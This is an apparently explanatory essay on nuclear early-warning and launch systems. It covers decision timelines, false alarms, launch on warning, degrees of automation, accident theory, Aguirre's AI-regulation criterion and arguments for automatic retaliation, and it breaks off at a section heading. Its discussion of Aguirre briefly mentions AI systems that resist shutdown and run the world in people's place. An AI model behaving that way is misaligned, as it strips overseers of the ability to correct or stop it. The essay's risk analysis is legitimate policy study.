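# Automated nuclear warning and retaliation systems: can a narrow machine end civilization?

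## How a sensor reading becomes a launch order

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of satellites, radars and computers that a state uses to detect a missile attack and report it to its leaders. It is part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and communications that the state uses to decide on nuclear use and send the order. Computers have scanned sensor data for signs of nuclear attack since the late 1950s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject, American command and control comprises, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and it must work before, during and after an attack.

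The computers in such an arrangement are narrow systems, which means that each is competent at only one kind of task, however fast or skilled it is. An airliner's autopilot, for example, can hold a course but cannot judge whether the flight should have left. The weapons behind the warning computers could kill a large part of humanity. Some writers take this as proof that a machine can contribute to a catastrophe without general intelligence. Others place the danger in the weapons and the people who command them, and some strategists argue that a machine that guarantees retaliation makes war less likely. They are all arguing about the same sequence of events, which published accounts describe most fully for the American system.

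### From exhaust plume to launch key

A large rocket gives off intense heat while its engines burn. The United States watches the whole surface of the Earth for this heat with infrared satellites, which send their data to ground stations for processing. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), reports then go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces from Omaha, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

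Radars detect the missile later because their beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves, so a ground radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The five large American warning radars in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts have a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missile started. Computers then use the radar tracks to estimate the launch point and the point of impact.

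Computers collate the satellite and radar data, and officers judge the result. The warning teams state how confident they are that missiles are on their way to North America, and their commanders then draw more and more senior people into a conference call. In a massive surprise attack, Knight-Boyle writes, the duty officers would probably bring in the president at once. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the talk turns to a nuclear strike, the Pentagon command center opens a formal decision conference, and the head of Strategic Command goes through the prepared strike options. A military aide keeps a copy of these options near the president in a briefcase known as the "football". (Knight-Boyle has the briefcase holding secure communications equipment as well; the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says it holds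 plans only.)

To give the order, the president reads a code from a card, which only confirms the president's identity to the command center. The center then converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a card from their own safe. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 silo missiles, and at the launch time they turn their keys to "vote" for launch. Two crews' votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people.

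### How much time is left to decide

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, former missile launch officer Blair (2019) gave a timeline for these steps during a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in an attack: none, medium or high |
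| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; officers confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
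| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the message and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American silo missiles fire |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |
| 50–60 | American warheads strike Russia |

On this timeline the president has seven minutes to decide, though other estimates range from two minutes to twelve. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces reports that analysts expect less than ten. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* repeats a figure of at most twelve, while Blair himself said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Ronald Reagan also gave six minutes in his memoir, quoted by Knight-Boyle, and doubted that anyone could apply reason in so short a time. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the lowest estimate, two or three minutes at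 best.

Much of the variation in these estimates probably comes from writers counting from different starting points. Lewis first subtracts the time that officers need to establish that the attack is real. Blair's table leaves a similar amount of time. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15 and the president has to decide by minute 17, he has two minutes to decide with reports from both kinds of sensor. All these figures are reconstructed from procedure and exercises, since nobody has carried out the full process during a real attack.

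Missiles launched from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time, the Congressional Research Service notes, which means about 15 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the briefing ends at minute 10, and the silo crews need about five minutes from the president's decision to the first launch, which leaves no time for deliberation. The officers would have to skip stages. If they had the president on the line at minute 4, as soon as the warning teams had stated their confidence, about six minutes would remain for both the briefing and the decision.

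### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

An early-warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm, or false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would escape detection for their whole flight. Making a detector sensitive enough to register the faintest rocket plumes reduces misses but increases false alarms, because the detector also reacts to more things that are not rockets.

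The United States guards against false alarms with "dual phenomenology". Before warning officers treat an attack as confirmed, they look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The difference in physics matters more than the number of sensors, because two satellites of the same design could both register the same patch of heat as a rocket. Radar would not detect a patch of heat on the ground as an object in space. Orbiting debris can show up on radar, but it would not have produced an exhaust plume for the satellites to detect a few minutes earlier. For the two sources to agree on a false attack, both would have to be wrong at matching times and places.

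A common-cause failure occurs when one fault defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent. Using both heat and radio-wave sensors removes many shared causes of sensor failure, but it doesn't prevent faults later in the system, where the same computers may handle both sensors' reports.

Waiting for satellites and radars to agree also takes time. Satellites report at minute 1, but radars report between minutes 10 and 15, when a third to a half of the missile's flight is over. The requirement that they agree governs how officers assess an attack, but it doesn't prevent a launch without that agreement. As Knight-Boyle points out, a president under severe time pressure may decide to launch before the ground radars have added any evidence.

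### Why silo missiles hurry the decision

The American deadline comes mostly from silo missiles. Their locations are fixed and known to adversaries, and a large first attack would probably target them. A president who wants to use them before they are destroyed has to launch them before the enemy warheads land, while the only evidence of an attack is sensor reports. This is called launch on warning, though American officials prefer the term "launch under attack".

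The idea of firing missiles on warning of an attack is as old as the warning sensors. In declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner observed in 1959 that electronic warning could give time to ready missiles "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". The first warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice. Soviet submarines strengthened the case for firing on warning because they could strike the silos at short notice. In another collection from the archive (2019), a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force of the time, suggests that firing on warning was the best military answer to that threat. The option entered the American nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

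The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with the surviving forces, which strategists call a second strike. Submarines exist largely for this purpose, because an enemy cannot destroy them in advance without finding them. Blair's table shows that they have little need for a rushed launch decision, since they begin to fire at minute 35 at the earliest, after Russian warheads have started to fall. They can fire only if somebody is still able to send them an order. Waiting gives the president time to learn what has happened and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, though any nuclear detonation on American soil would itself be a catastrophe.

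Defenders of prompt launch reply that waiting can be the worse choice. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon, list the loss of forces and of command and control among the circumstances in which quick use may help the United States. They add that a president can always hold fire and gather more information, which is true in law and procedure. Blair thought the pressure of the protocol could overwhelm that freedom, and compared the president to a conductor on a runaway train. Neither claim has had a real test, but the timings lend Blair some support, because a president who takes a few more minutes to think has in effect decided not to use the silo missiles.

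An order to launch silo missiles is also final. The missiles can leave two minutes after their crews receive it, and after that nobody can disarm them or call them back. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes and then coasts to its target. A radio link that let its owners abort it would also give an enemy a signal to imitate. A commander can recall bombers on the way, since those based in the United States need eight to twelve hours to reach the point where they release their weapons. A president who learns at minute 25 that the warning was mistaken can stop the bombers and probably the submarines, but not the silo missiles, which have already launched.

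### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want a nuclear force that always fires when they order it to and never fires otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, named this the "always/never dilemma" (Brown and Lewis also credit Peter Stein). The organizational scholar Scott Sagan did much to popularize the phrase. In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he describes commanders who must be able to destroy an enormous range of targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year, and concludes that their superiors have asked them "to do the impossible".

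Every lock, code and additional key-holder makes an unwanted launch less likely but also adds a way for a wanted launch to fail. The launch crews' vote is a compromise between these risks. One crew cannot complete a launch alone, which helps prevent an unwanted launch ("never"). Two of the five crews can, so a wanted launch can still go ahead if the other three die or refuse ("always"). Brown and Lewis also cite Sagan's description of alert forces as "tightly coupled", meaning that one step triggers the next with little time for anyone to notice a mistake and improvise.

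Proposals to "de-alert" the missiles would make a launch take hours or days to prepare, for example by storing warheads separately or piling earth over the silos. Brown and Lewis report the Pentagon's objection that in a crisis both sides would race to undo these measures, and each would be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Brown and Lewis would instead leave some missiles ready and change the president's instructions so that the armed forces plan and practise for retaliation over days.

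"Never" covers several failures, and the safeguards prevent some better than others. Knight-Boyle judges the American system strong against accidents and against launches that no president has ordered. But identity codes, sealed cards and paired keys would not stop a launch that a president ordered because of a mistaken warning, since they test whether the order is genuine without testing whether the attack is real. The crews who turn the keys have almost no information about why the order came, and they have to assume that their superiors checked.

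### Four degrees of automation

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without further human input once somebody has switched it on. A thermostat is quite autonomous, since nobody approves each firing of the boiler. An actuator is the thing in the world that a system can set in motion. The thermostat's actuator is the boiler, and in nuclear command the actuators are the nuclear forces and the orders that move them. Narrowness, autonomy and the power of the actuator vary independently. Connecting the same thermostat to a blast furnace would not make it cleverer or more autonomous, but its errors would do far more damage.

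Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain why such errors are to be expected. For decades, automation in nuclear operations has consisted mainly of hand-written if-then rules. These rules work reliably in situations their designers foresaw but often work badly in new ones, because the machine has only these rules to follow.

The chain can operate at four levels of automation. At the lowest, the machine detects, compares and raises an alarm, and people do the rest. Present American warning systems work this way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes them as semi-automated and dependent on human operators to interpret incoming data, although developers are now trying to add machine learning.

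A machine goes further when it changes the readiness of forces, for example, if an alarm automatically sent bomber crews to their aircraft or unlocked missiles without firing them. Commanders could still reverse such a step, but an adversary might notice it before they did so and take it for preparation to attack.

A machine may go further and, under set conditions, transfer the authority to launch from the national leadership to someone else, such as a few duty officers in a bunker, without launching anything itself. Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is destroyed, may work this way, though Horowitz and colleagues caution that accounts of how it works differ.

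At the highest degree of automation, the machine fires without human involvement once someone has switched it on. The doomsday device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the familiar example.

At every degree short of that last one, a human is still in the loop, meaning that nothing launches until a person acts to allow it. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish this from a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine and can intervene, but whose consent the machine doesn't need. The distinction determines what happens if nobody responds. In the American chain as Blair and Knight-Boyle describe it, missiles stay in their silos if no order arrives, so the chain is fail-safe in that respect. In a fail-deadly system, loss of contact or control leads towards launch.

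A person in the loop may still add little independent judgment. People who work with a good but imperfect automated system tend to accept its output even when it conflicts with their own evidence or training, a habit known as automation bias. An officer with this bias can take every step the procedure requires based only on the machine's report.

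## Whether the danger lies in the machine or in the weapons

Suppose an early-warning computer reported an attack that was not happening, and a president launched the silo-based missiles in response. Some people would blame the computer, since the president would not have given the order without its report, and they would want to restrict what a machine may control or advise on. Others would blame the missiles and the plan to fire them within minutes, since in a country without such a plan the same report would have led to phone calls and a repair. They would want to shrink the arsenals and slow down the launch plans.

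### Why a one-task machine may have no useful ceiling on harm

A chess program can lose a game and can do nothing worse, and examples like this make narrow systems look safe. But as with the thermostat and the blast furnace, the safety comes from what the program controls. The full argument has five steps:

1. How much harm a system can do depends on what it can set in motion, either directly or through people who act on its output, and on whether anyone can stop the result in time.
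2. Neither of these depends on how many subjects the system has mastered.
3. A system with one skill can set nuclear forces in motion if people give it control of them, or if they act on its reports.
4. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and a state that launches on warning has only minutes in which to stop a mistaken launch.
5. Therefore the narrowness of such a system puts no useful ceiling on the harm it can do.

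A launch computer can do no more damage than the arsenal it controls, but that limit offers little protection. The physicist Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that he saw no basis for claiming that arsenals were small enough to guarantee the survival of most humans.

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack. A general system might find ways to act that nobody gave it, for example by writing software or persuading people, whereas a narrow system has only the connections its builders provided. Narrowness therefore rules out many routes to disaster, which largely explains why most narrow systems are harmless. The premise still holds if it is limited to systems that already have the dangerous connection, because a launch computer that could also translate text would do no more damage with the same missiles.

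The conclusion concerns how large the harm could be and leaves open how likely it is. A machine could be capable of starting a nuclear war and still have almost no chance of doing so.

The argument covers the American warning computers, which do not fire by themselves, only because premise 1 includes the words "through people who act on its output". But those words also make it cover many other things, such as a forged telegram that could lead people to start a war. The warning computer differs from the telegram in that officers have rehearsed acting on its reports and have very little time to check them. But the rehearsals and the deadline belong to the launch plan at least as much as to the computer.

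### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The best-known reason to expect serious errors comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1979 he agreed to write a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. As he recalled in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he soon decided that the complexity and tight coupling of the plant's organization explained the accident. He developed the idea in a 1984 book of the same name.

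Perrow used "complexity" to mean that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily follow. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explained that an assembly line has many parts but is not complex in this sense, because a failure in the middle of the line won't interact unexpectedly with anything else. *Normal Accidents*, a review from the American healthcare research agency AHRQ, explains that tight coupling puts a time limit on a process once it has started. Sagan also saw tight coupling in alert forces. Coupling can change, and Perrow thought that air traffic control had become somewhat less tightly coupled after separation rules and narrow routes came in.

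Small failures are inevitable in any large system. In a complex and tightly coupled one, a few of them can occasionally combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system works, even if it is rare. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He added that perhaps a complex, tightly coupled system should not exist if it also has the potential for catastrophe.

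Launch on warning is tightly coupled almost by definition, because the missiles' flight time sets a deadline for every later step. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can tighten the coupling further by running the steps at machine speed. They also describe a software malfunction that nobody had foreseen, which made eight American F-22 fighter jets lose their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Having eight aircraft gave no protection, presumably because they all ran the same software.

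Perrow argued that the warnings and safeguards usually added after an accident also add complexity, and so may create new kinds of accident. Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

Scott Sagan, who popularized the always/never dilemma, applied this theory to nuclear weapons. According to Princeton University Press, he searched formerly classified archives and uncovered a hidden history of close calls. In the abstract of *Limits of safety*, he lists three conditions that limit how safe a nuclear organization can be. These organizations are so complex that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-cause failures. They are also tightly coupled, so when one system fails, others quickly follow. Their members also have their own interests to protect, which limits what the organization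 learns from accidents.

Sagan illustrated the last condition in his American Scholar review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, a history of American nuclear accidents. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, pushed for safer warheads, often against Air Force officials and officers who feared a loss of readiness. After a Titan missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, the secretary of the Air Force told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate" and added that accidents happen.

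Some people who study accidents are less pessimistic. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes two main schools of thought. Perrow and Sagan belong to one. The other studies "high reliability organizations", which run hazardous technology with few accidents, and credits their record to practices such as training, redundancy and a culture of reporting mistakes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that these lessons carry over to complex, high-risk systems. But Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, is more hopeful than Perrow about managing such systems safely. In the Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, she points out that none of the false alarms in nuclear command over 50 years led to a loss, and credits this mostly to very conservative engineering. She worries that future designers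 will give in to the temptation to use new and untrustworthy techniques.

Perrow treated the missile warning network as a partial success. *Normal Accident Theory*, by the blogger iang (2004), reproduces a summary of Perrow's book by the software developer Dan Bricklin. The summary describes the network as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators plenty of information. The network produced several false alarms a day in the early 1980s, usually from weather or birds, but officers dismissed most of them quickly because other sensors did not confirm them.

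Sagan's work supports the pessimists better than Perrow's general theory does, because it deals directly with nuclear forces. The clean record that Leveson cites is evidence against a high yearly risk but much weaker evidence against a small one, and even a small risk may be too large with nuclear weapons.

Perrow's theory also gives no reason to single out the computer. Horowitz and colleagues note that normal accidents happen in manual systems too. When Perrow wrote that "the system" caused the accident, he meant everything from the valves to the management. In the nuclear case, the system includes the missiles and the deadline.

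### Why the weapons and launch plans may matter more

No warning computer is known to have launched a nuclear weapon. People decide whether to fire in response to a warning, and in every false alarm so far they have decided not to. Officials have found this reassuring. In 1980, for example, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that human safeguards would keep false warnings from escalating.

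Bruce Blair, the former launch officer whose timeline gives a president seven minutes, agreed that people make the decision but was not much reassured by it. He campaigned for decades against launch on warning because he thought the danger came from keeping missiles ready to fire and from the deadline this sets for the president. Under a plan to retaliate only after an attack, a false alarm would end when no warheads arrived.

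Blair's argument is hard to reconcile with Brown's assurance. Human judgment offers less protection when people have less time to judge a report. If Blair is right about the deadline, the computer's accuracy matters a great deal, because the people who receive its report can do little to check it.

Tegmark's breakdown of the risk also attributes most of it to human decisions. He imagines the world's nuclear forces as a single device with two knobs, one for its total explosive power and one for the probability that it goes off in a given year. When he wrote in 2015, the world had about 16,000 nuclear weapons, and he estimated that about 4,000 could be launched within minutes. Missiles had also become accurate enough to destroy silos, and submarines could hit most silos within 7 to 13 minutes. These advances in weapons, not faults in warning computers, made a first strike more tempting and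 shortened the time to respond. He thought this had led the United States and Russia to keep thousands of missiles ready to launch on warning.

His list of causes of close calls includes computer malfunction, but also faulty intelligence, navigation errors, a bomber crash and a satellite explosion. He gives particular credit to Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Arkhipov reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were trying to force the submarine to the surface, a danger that involved no early-warning computer.

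These writers also believe that people could reduce the risk without giving up deterrence. *On the Brink*, Sagan's review of Schlosser's book, concludes that no goal for the American arsenal requires more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Tegmark goes further and argues that no country can justify more than 200 weapons in total, since the threat of destroying 200 cities would deter anyone.

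The launch plan looks like a larger part of the problem than the computers if we imagine removing each in turn. If only the plan were removed, a false alarm could not set off a launch within minutes. Removing only the computers would leave officers to interpret raw sensor signals against the same deadline, and they might well make more mistakes.

But the comparison leaves out that a plan to launch on warning depends on computers. The computer scientist Borning (1987) observed that warning times in nuclear strategy are so short that computers are necessary to analyze the data and control communications. Without them, a state could hardly launch on warning. Strategists wanted a fast response, and engineers built machines that made one possible. A state that keeps the plan therefore has to keep relying on the machines.

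### Three ways a machine could be said to end civilization

The sentence "the machine ended civilization" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs.

**The machine fired alone.** If somebody switched on a computer with the authority to launch, and it launched without further human input, it would be natural to call the machine the cause, although people built it and gave it that authority. Horowitz and colleagues would call a mistaken launch of this kind accidental escalation, in which a state escalates without intending to, for example because of a malfunction. The numbered argument applies most simply to this case, but it is uncertain whether any such machine exists, and Perimeter may not be one.

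A warning computer could mislead the people who launch the weapons. If it reported a false attack and the president believed the report, the crews would be carrying out a valid order. Similarly, a surgeon might remove a healthy kidney because the hospital's software attached another patient's scan to the file. An inquiry would examine the software and ask why nobody had time to check, as well as reviewing what the surgeon did. The American launch procedure allows this kind of error because it verifies that the order is valid without verifying that the attack is real.

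**An automated system can speed up a crisis that people have made.** When two states are already close to war, automated warnings or alerts leave their leaders less time to find a way out. One false reading could be enough. According to Bricklin's summary of Perrow, American officers checked an alarm partly against intelligence on what Soviet forces were doing, even though those forces might have been responding to American moves or to false alarms of their own. So a false alarm could lead the United States to raise the readiness of its forces, and Soviet commanders would detect the change and raise theirs. American officers looking for confirmation of the original alarm would then find that Soviet forces really were preparing for war.

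Horowitz and colleagues use "inadvertent escalation" to mean that a state deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses an adversary's red line. Both sides do this in the example. The machine started the sequence, but the hostility, the forces and the habit of answering one alert with another already existed.

Blair's emphasis on posture applies very well to the crisis that people created. It applies fairly well to the misled president, because the deadline keeps him from waiting for better evidence. It applies less well to a machine that fires alone, since slower launch plans would help only if they also covered the machine. The claim that existing American computers could end civilization is therefore defensible only in the sense that they could mislead a president or speed up a crisis. The claim that a computer could do it alone depends on the assumption that some state has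 connected one to its weapons in a way that, according to published accounts, the United States has not.

### Aguirre's three-property criterion

Proposals to regulate AI raise the same question, because a regulator has to decide which features make a system dangerous. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes three. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization that Tegmark also helped to found. His essay calls on governments to stop the development of AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. He defines the three properties as follows:

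- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. Financial trading bots qualify.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, qualifies.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies although it is narrow.

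Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, so they would have to pay even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbor" and be liable only if they were at fault. He also proposes licensing tiers that involve safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

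| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus requirements such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
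| Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The scheme's outright prohibition applies to computing power. Systems with all three properties could in principle be approved, but the campaign website Keep the Future Human states that nobody should build them until people can guarantee their security. Aguirre argues that no one currently knows how to do that.

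*Keep the Future Human* says in "Engineering the future", its chapter on what to build instead, that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. It calls controllable systems "tools" but warns that tools are not inherently safe. It contrasts a chainsaw, which can kill its owner but has no will of its own, with a pet tiger.

A computer that detected missile launches as well as a human expert and could fire in response would be strong in autonomy and intelligence but very narrow. It would fall in the tier for systems strong in two properties, alongside many that could do far less damage. As the liability rules are worded, its developer could also apply for the safe harbor for narrow systems, though an agency or auditor would have to approve it. The tiers rank systems by what they can do by themselves, but most of the danger here comes from the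 weapons people have connected to the system.

### Objections to using the nuclear case

A defender of Aguirre could say that the warning computers of 1979 and 1980 are irrelevant to his proposal, because he defines AI as software that learns from data or experience, and those machines followed instructions that people had written. The defender could add that the computers would be weak in all three properties on Aguirre's scale, so it is wrong to call them two-property systems. They were narrow, they only passed on reports, and nobody would have called them expert judges of whether a war had begun.

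This objection is correct, and anyone who cites the old false alarms as failures of two-property AI has misread the definitions. But it does little to defend the criterion. If a false alarm from a computer in the lowest tier can lead a president to launch missiles, then at least one system in that tier should face requirements. The designers could also replace the computer's written rules with a modern learning system, which would raise its score without changing the missiles.

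A narrow system probably could not do this job reliably, either. In a footnote on self-driving cars, Aguirre writes that driving looks like a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Judging whether an attack is real probably takes at least as much knowledge, including a sense of how an enemy would begin a war. Tegmark argues that a computer in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning in 1983, would have followed the protocol. So a system's narrowness may make a mistake more likely in this job, and it does not limit the damage.

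Aguirre's criterion is about losing control of AI. He is mainly concerned with systems that could outthink people, resist shutdown and end up running the world in their place. A warning computer cannot do any of that, so it would be unfair to fault his criterion for missing nuclear accidents, which it was not designed to catch.

That defends the criterion well as a test for one kind of danger, but less well as a basis for everything Aguirre builds on it. He lists physical catastrophes and great-power war among the reasons to restrict advanced AI, so he is concerned about more than losing control. He also writes that tools pose "risks we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies", and contrasts these with existential threats to human agency and civilization. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because states have governed them for 80 years and they still threaten civilization.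 A danger can therefore be both governable and existential, and the same is true of the risk from a narrow machine that is part of it.

His essay has rules that address some of this. He wants people to keep the important decisions and any autonomous system to come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. It is hard to see how anyone could supply a convincing probability for a machine that launches missiles, since no real attack has ever tested one, so his rules would probably keep a machine from firing alone, whatever its score on the three properties. They would do less about a machine that misleads a president, because the president would still be making the important decision.

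The liability rules and licenses also leave a practical gap, because they are written mainly for companies, while the builders of a nuclear command system work for a state. Aguirre criticizes the European Union's AI Act for its limited reach and notes that it exempts military AI. In the chapter on what to build instead, he writes that any AI in weapons or command and control must be trustworthy and secure, and that the AI of 2025 was neither, but his tiers contain no special rule for such a system.

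One objection is that a launch computer is dangerous only because a government chose to connect it to missiles, so the nuclear case is evidence about governments and has little to do with machines.

The first half is true, and premise 3 already includes it. But people also choose to build general and autonomous AI, and Aguirre insists that they could choose otherwise. If human choice ruled out the machine as part of the explanation for a nuclear disaster, it would also rule it out for a disaster involving general AI. A choice made years earlier also gives little protection in a crisis, because the officer on duty did not design the system, and the government that did could not foresee every situation in which it would operate.

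Delegating the choice to launch may also make it easier to accept. Tegmark imagines that a friend of the president carries the launch codes beside her heart, so the president would have to stab her to get them and would surely hesitate. Pressing a button takes less resolve, and handing the decision to a computer takes even less, because the president only approves what it should do if something happens in the future. On this view, the machine changes the human choice by letting a leader arrange for mass killing without ever deciding to do it.

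The objection is right about where a regulator should look. Aguirre comes close to saying so in another footnote, where he suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The reason can only be what people could do with its output. The same reasoning would put a nuclear warning computer in a high tier, however simple it was. It would also add to the three questions about autonomy, generality and intelligence a fourth about what the system can set in motion and whether anyone can stop it.

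If a machine with launch authority could end civilization, that would be enough to justify banning it. The same finding about a warning computer would do little to settle policy, because no state with missiles on alert will give up warning of an attack. A regulator could demand better software and more independent sensors, but only a change in the launch plan would give the president more time to decide.

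## The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists think that a machine, like a new launch plan, could give a leader more time. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Defenders of automatic retaliation also claim that a machine makes the threat to retaliate easier to believe, and that new weapons will soon leave people too little time to respond without one. Few of them would let the machine launch the weapons itself. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use. They don't advocate it either, although their experiments supply most of the evidence that it might work.

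### Why an enemy might believe a machine

A nuclear threat deters only if the other side believes it. Suppose country A threatens to destroy country B if B attacks first. Once B has attacked, firing back will not restore A's destroyed cities and may bring a further attack on whatever is left. B could bet that A's surviving leaders would be unwilling to retaliate, or that no one able to give the order would survive. If a machine retaliated automatically, B could not count on either.

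The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem of unwillingness to retaliate with the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Political scientists call giving up an option to gain this kind of advantage "tying hands".

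Most nuclear threats are weaker than a threat of automatic retaliation because the leader can still back down. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader raises the risk of a war that he would never start on purpose. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in for fear that the first will slip.

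Suppose that defying a threat is worth *v* to the threatened state, that a nuclear strike would do it harm *c*, and that it expects defiance to bring the strike with probability *p*. It should give in if *p* × *c* is greater than *v*. If the harm would be fifty times what defiance is worth, a probability of just over 2 percent is enough. When a human leader makes the threat, *p* may be lower than that, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

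The strategist Herman Kahn had already taken this idea to its limit. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer that would destroy all human life if its owner's enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn agreed that such a threat would be frightening and credible, but he rejected the machine because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. *Dr. Strangelove* borrowed the device, and the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes the film's Soviets as having pursued the "always" side of the always/never dilemma too far.

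The formula also applies to an aggressor. A state that has just seized a neighbor's territory could use the same machine to keep others from helping the neighbor. Schwartz and Horowitz chose to study this use.

### Why a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait

Suppose a leader has a few minutes to respond to a warning and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the attack is real. Firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but if he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can give the order, and his country may never retaliate. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate could push him to fire on evidence he knows is weak.

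Suppose a leader who has been warned of an attack can switch on a system that will retaliate if warheads land and the leadership falls silent. He can then wait without putting retaliation at risk. If the alarm is false, no warheads land, the conditions for launch never occur, and he can switch the system off. Former Soviet officers have given this as the purpose of Perimeter, which reportedly checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership before it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker.

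The argument works only for a machine that reacts to nuclear explosions. A machine that reacted to early warning would fire just when the leader wanted to wait. The enemy doesn't have to know about the machine, because even a secret one can reassure a leader who trusts it. Nobody has been able to test whether a leader would trust it enough to wait through an apparent attack.

Anything else that guarantees retaliation should bring the same relief. Submarines at sea provide that guarantee for the United States. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances, so killing the president would not necessarily have prevented retaliation. An automatic system is therefore most useful to a state whose submarines, communications or leaders an enemy could destroy early. Horowitz and colleagues expected such states to find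 risky automation most attractive. They added that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

### Whether shorter warning times call for automation

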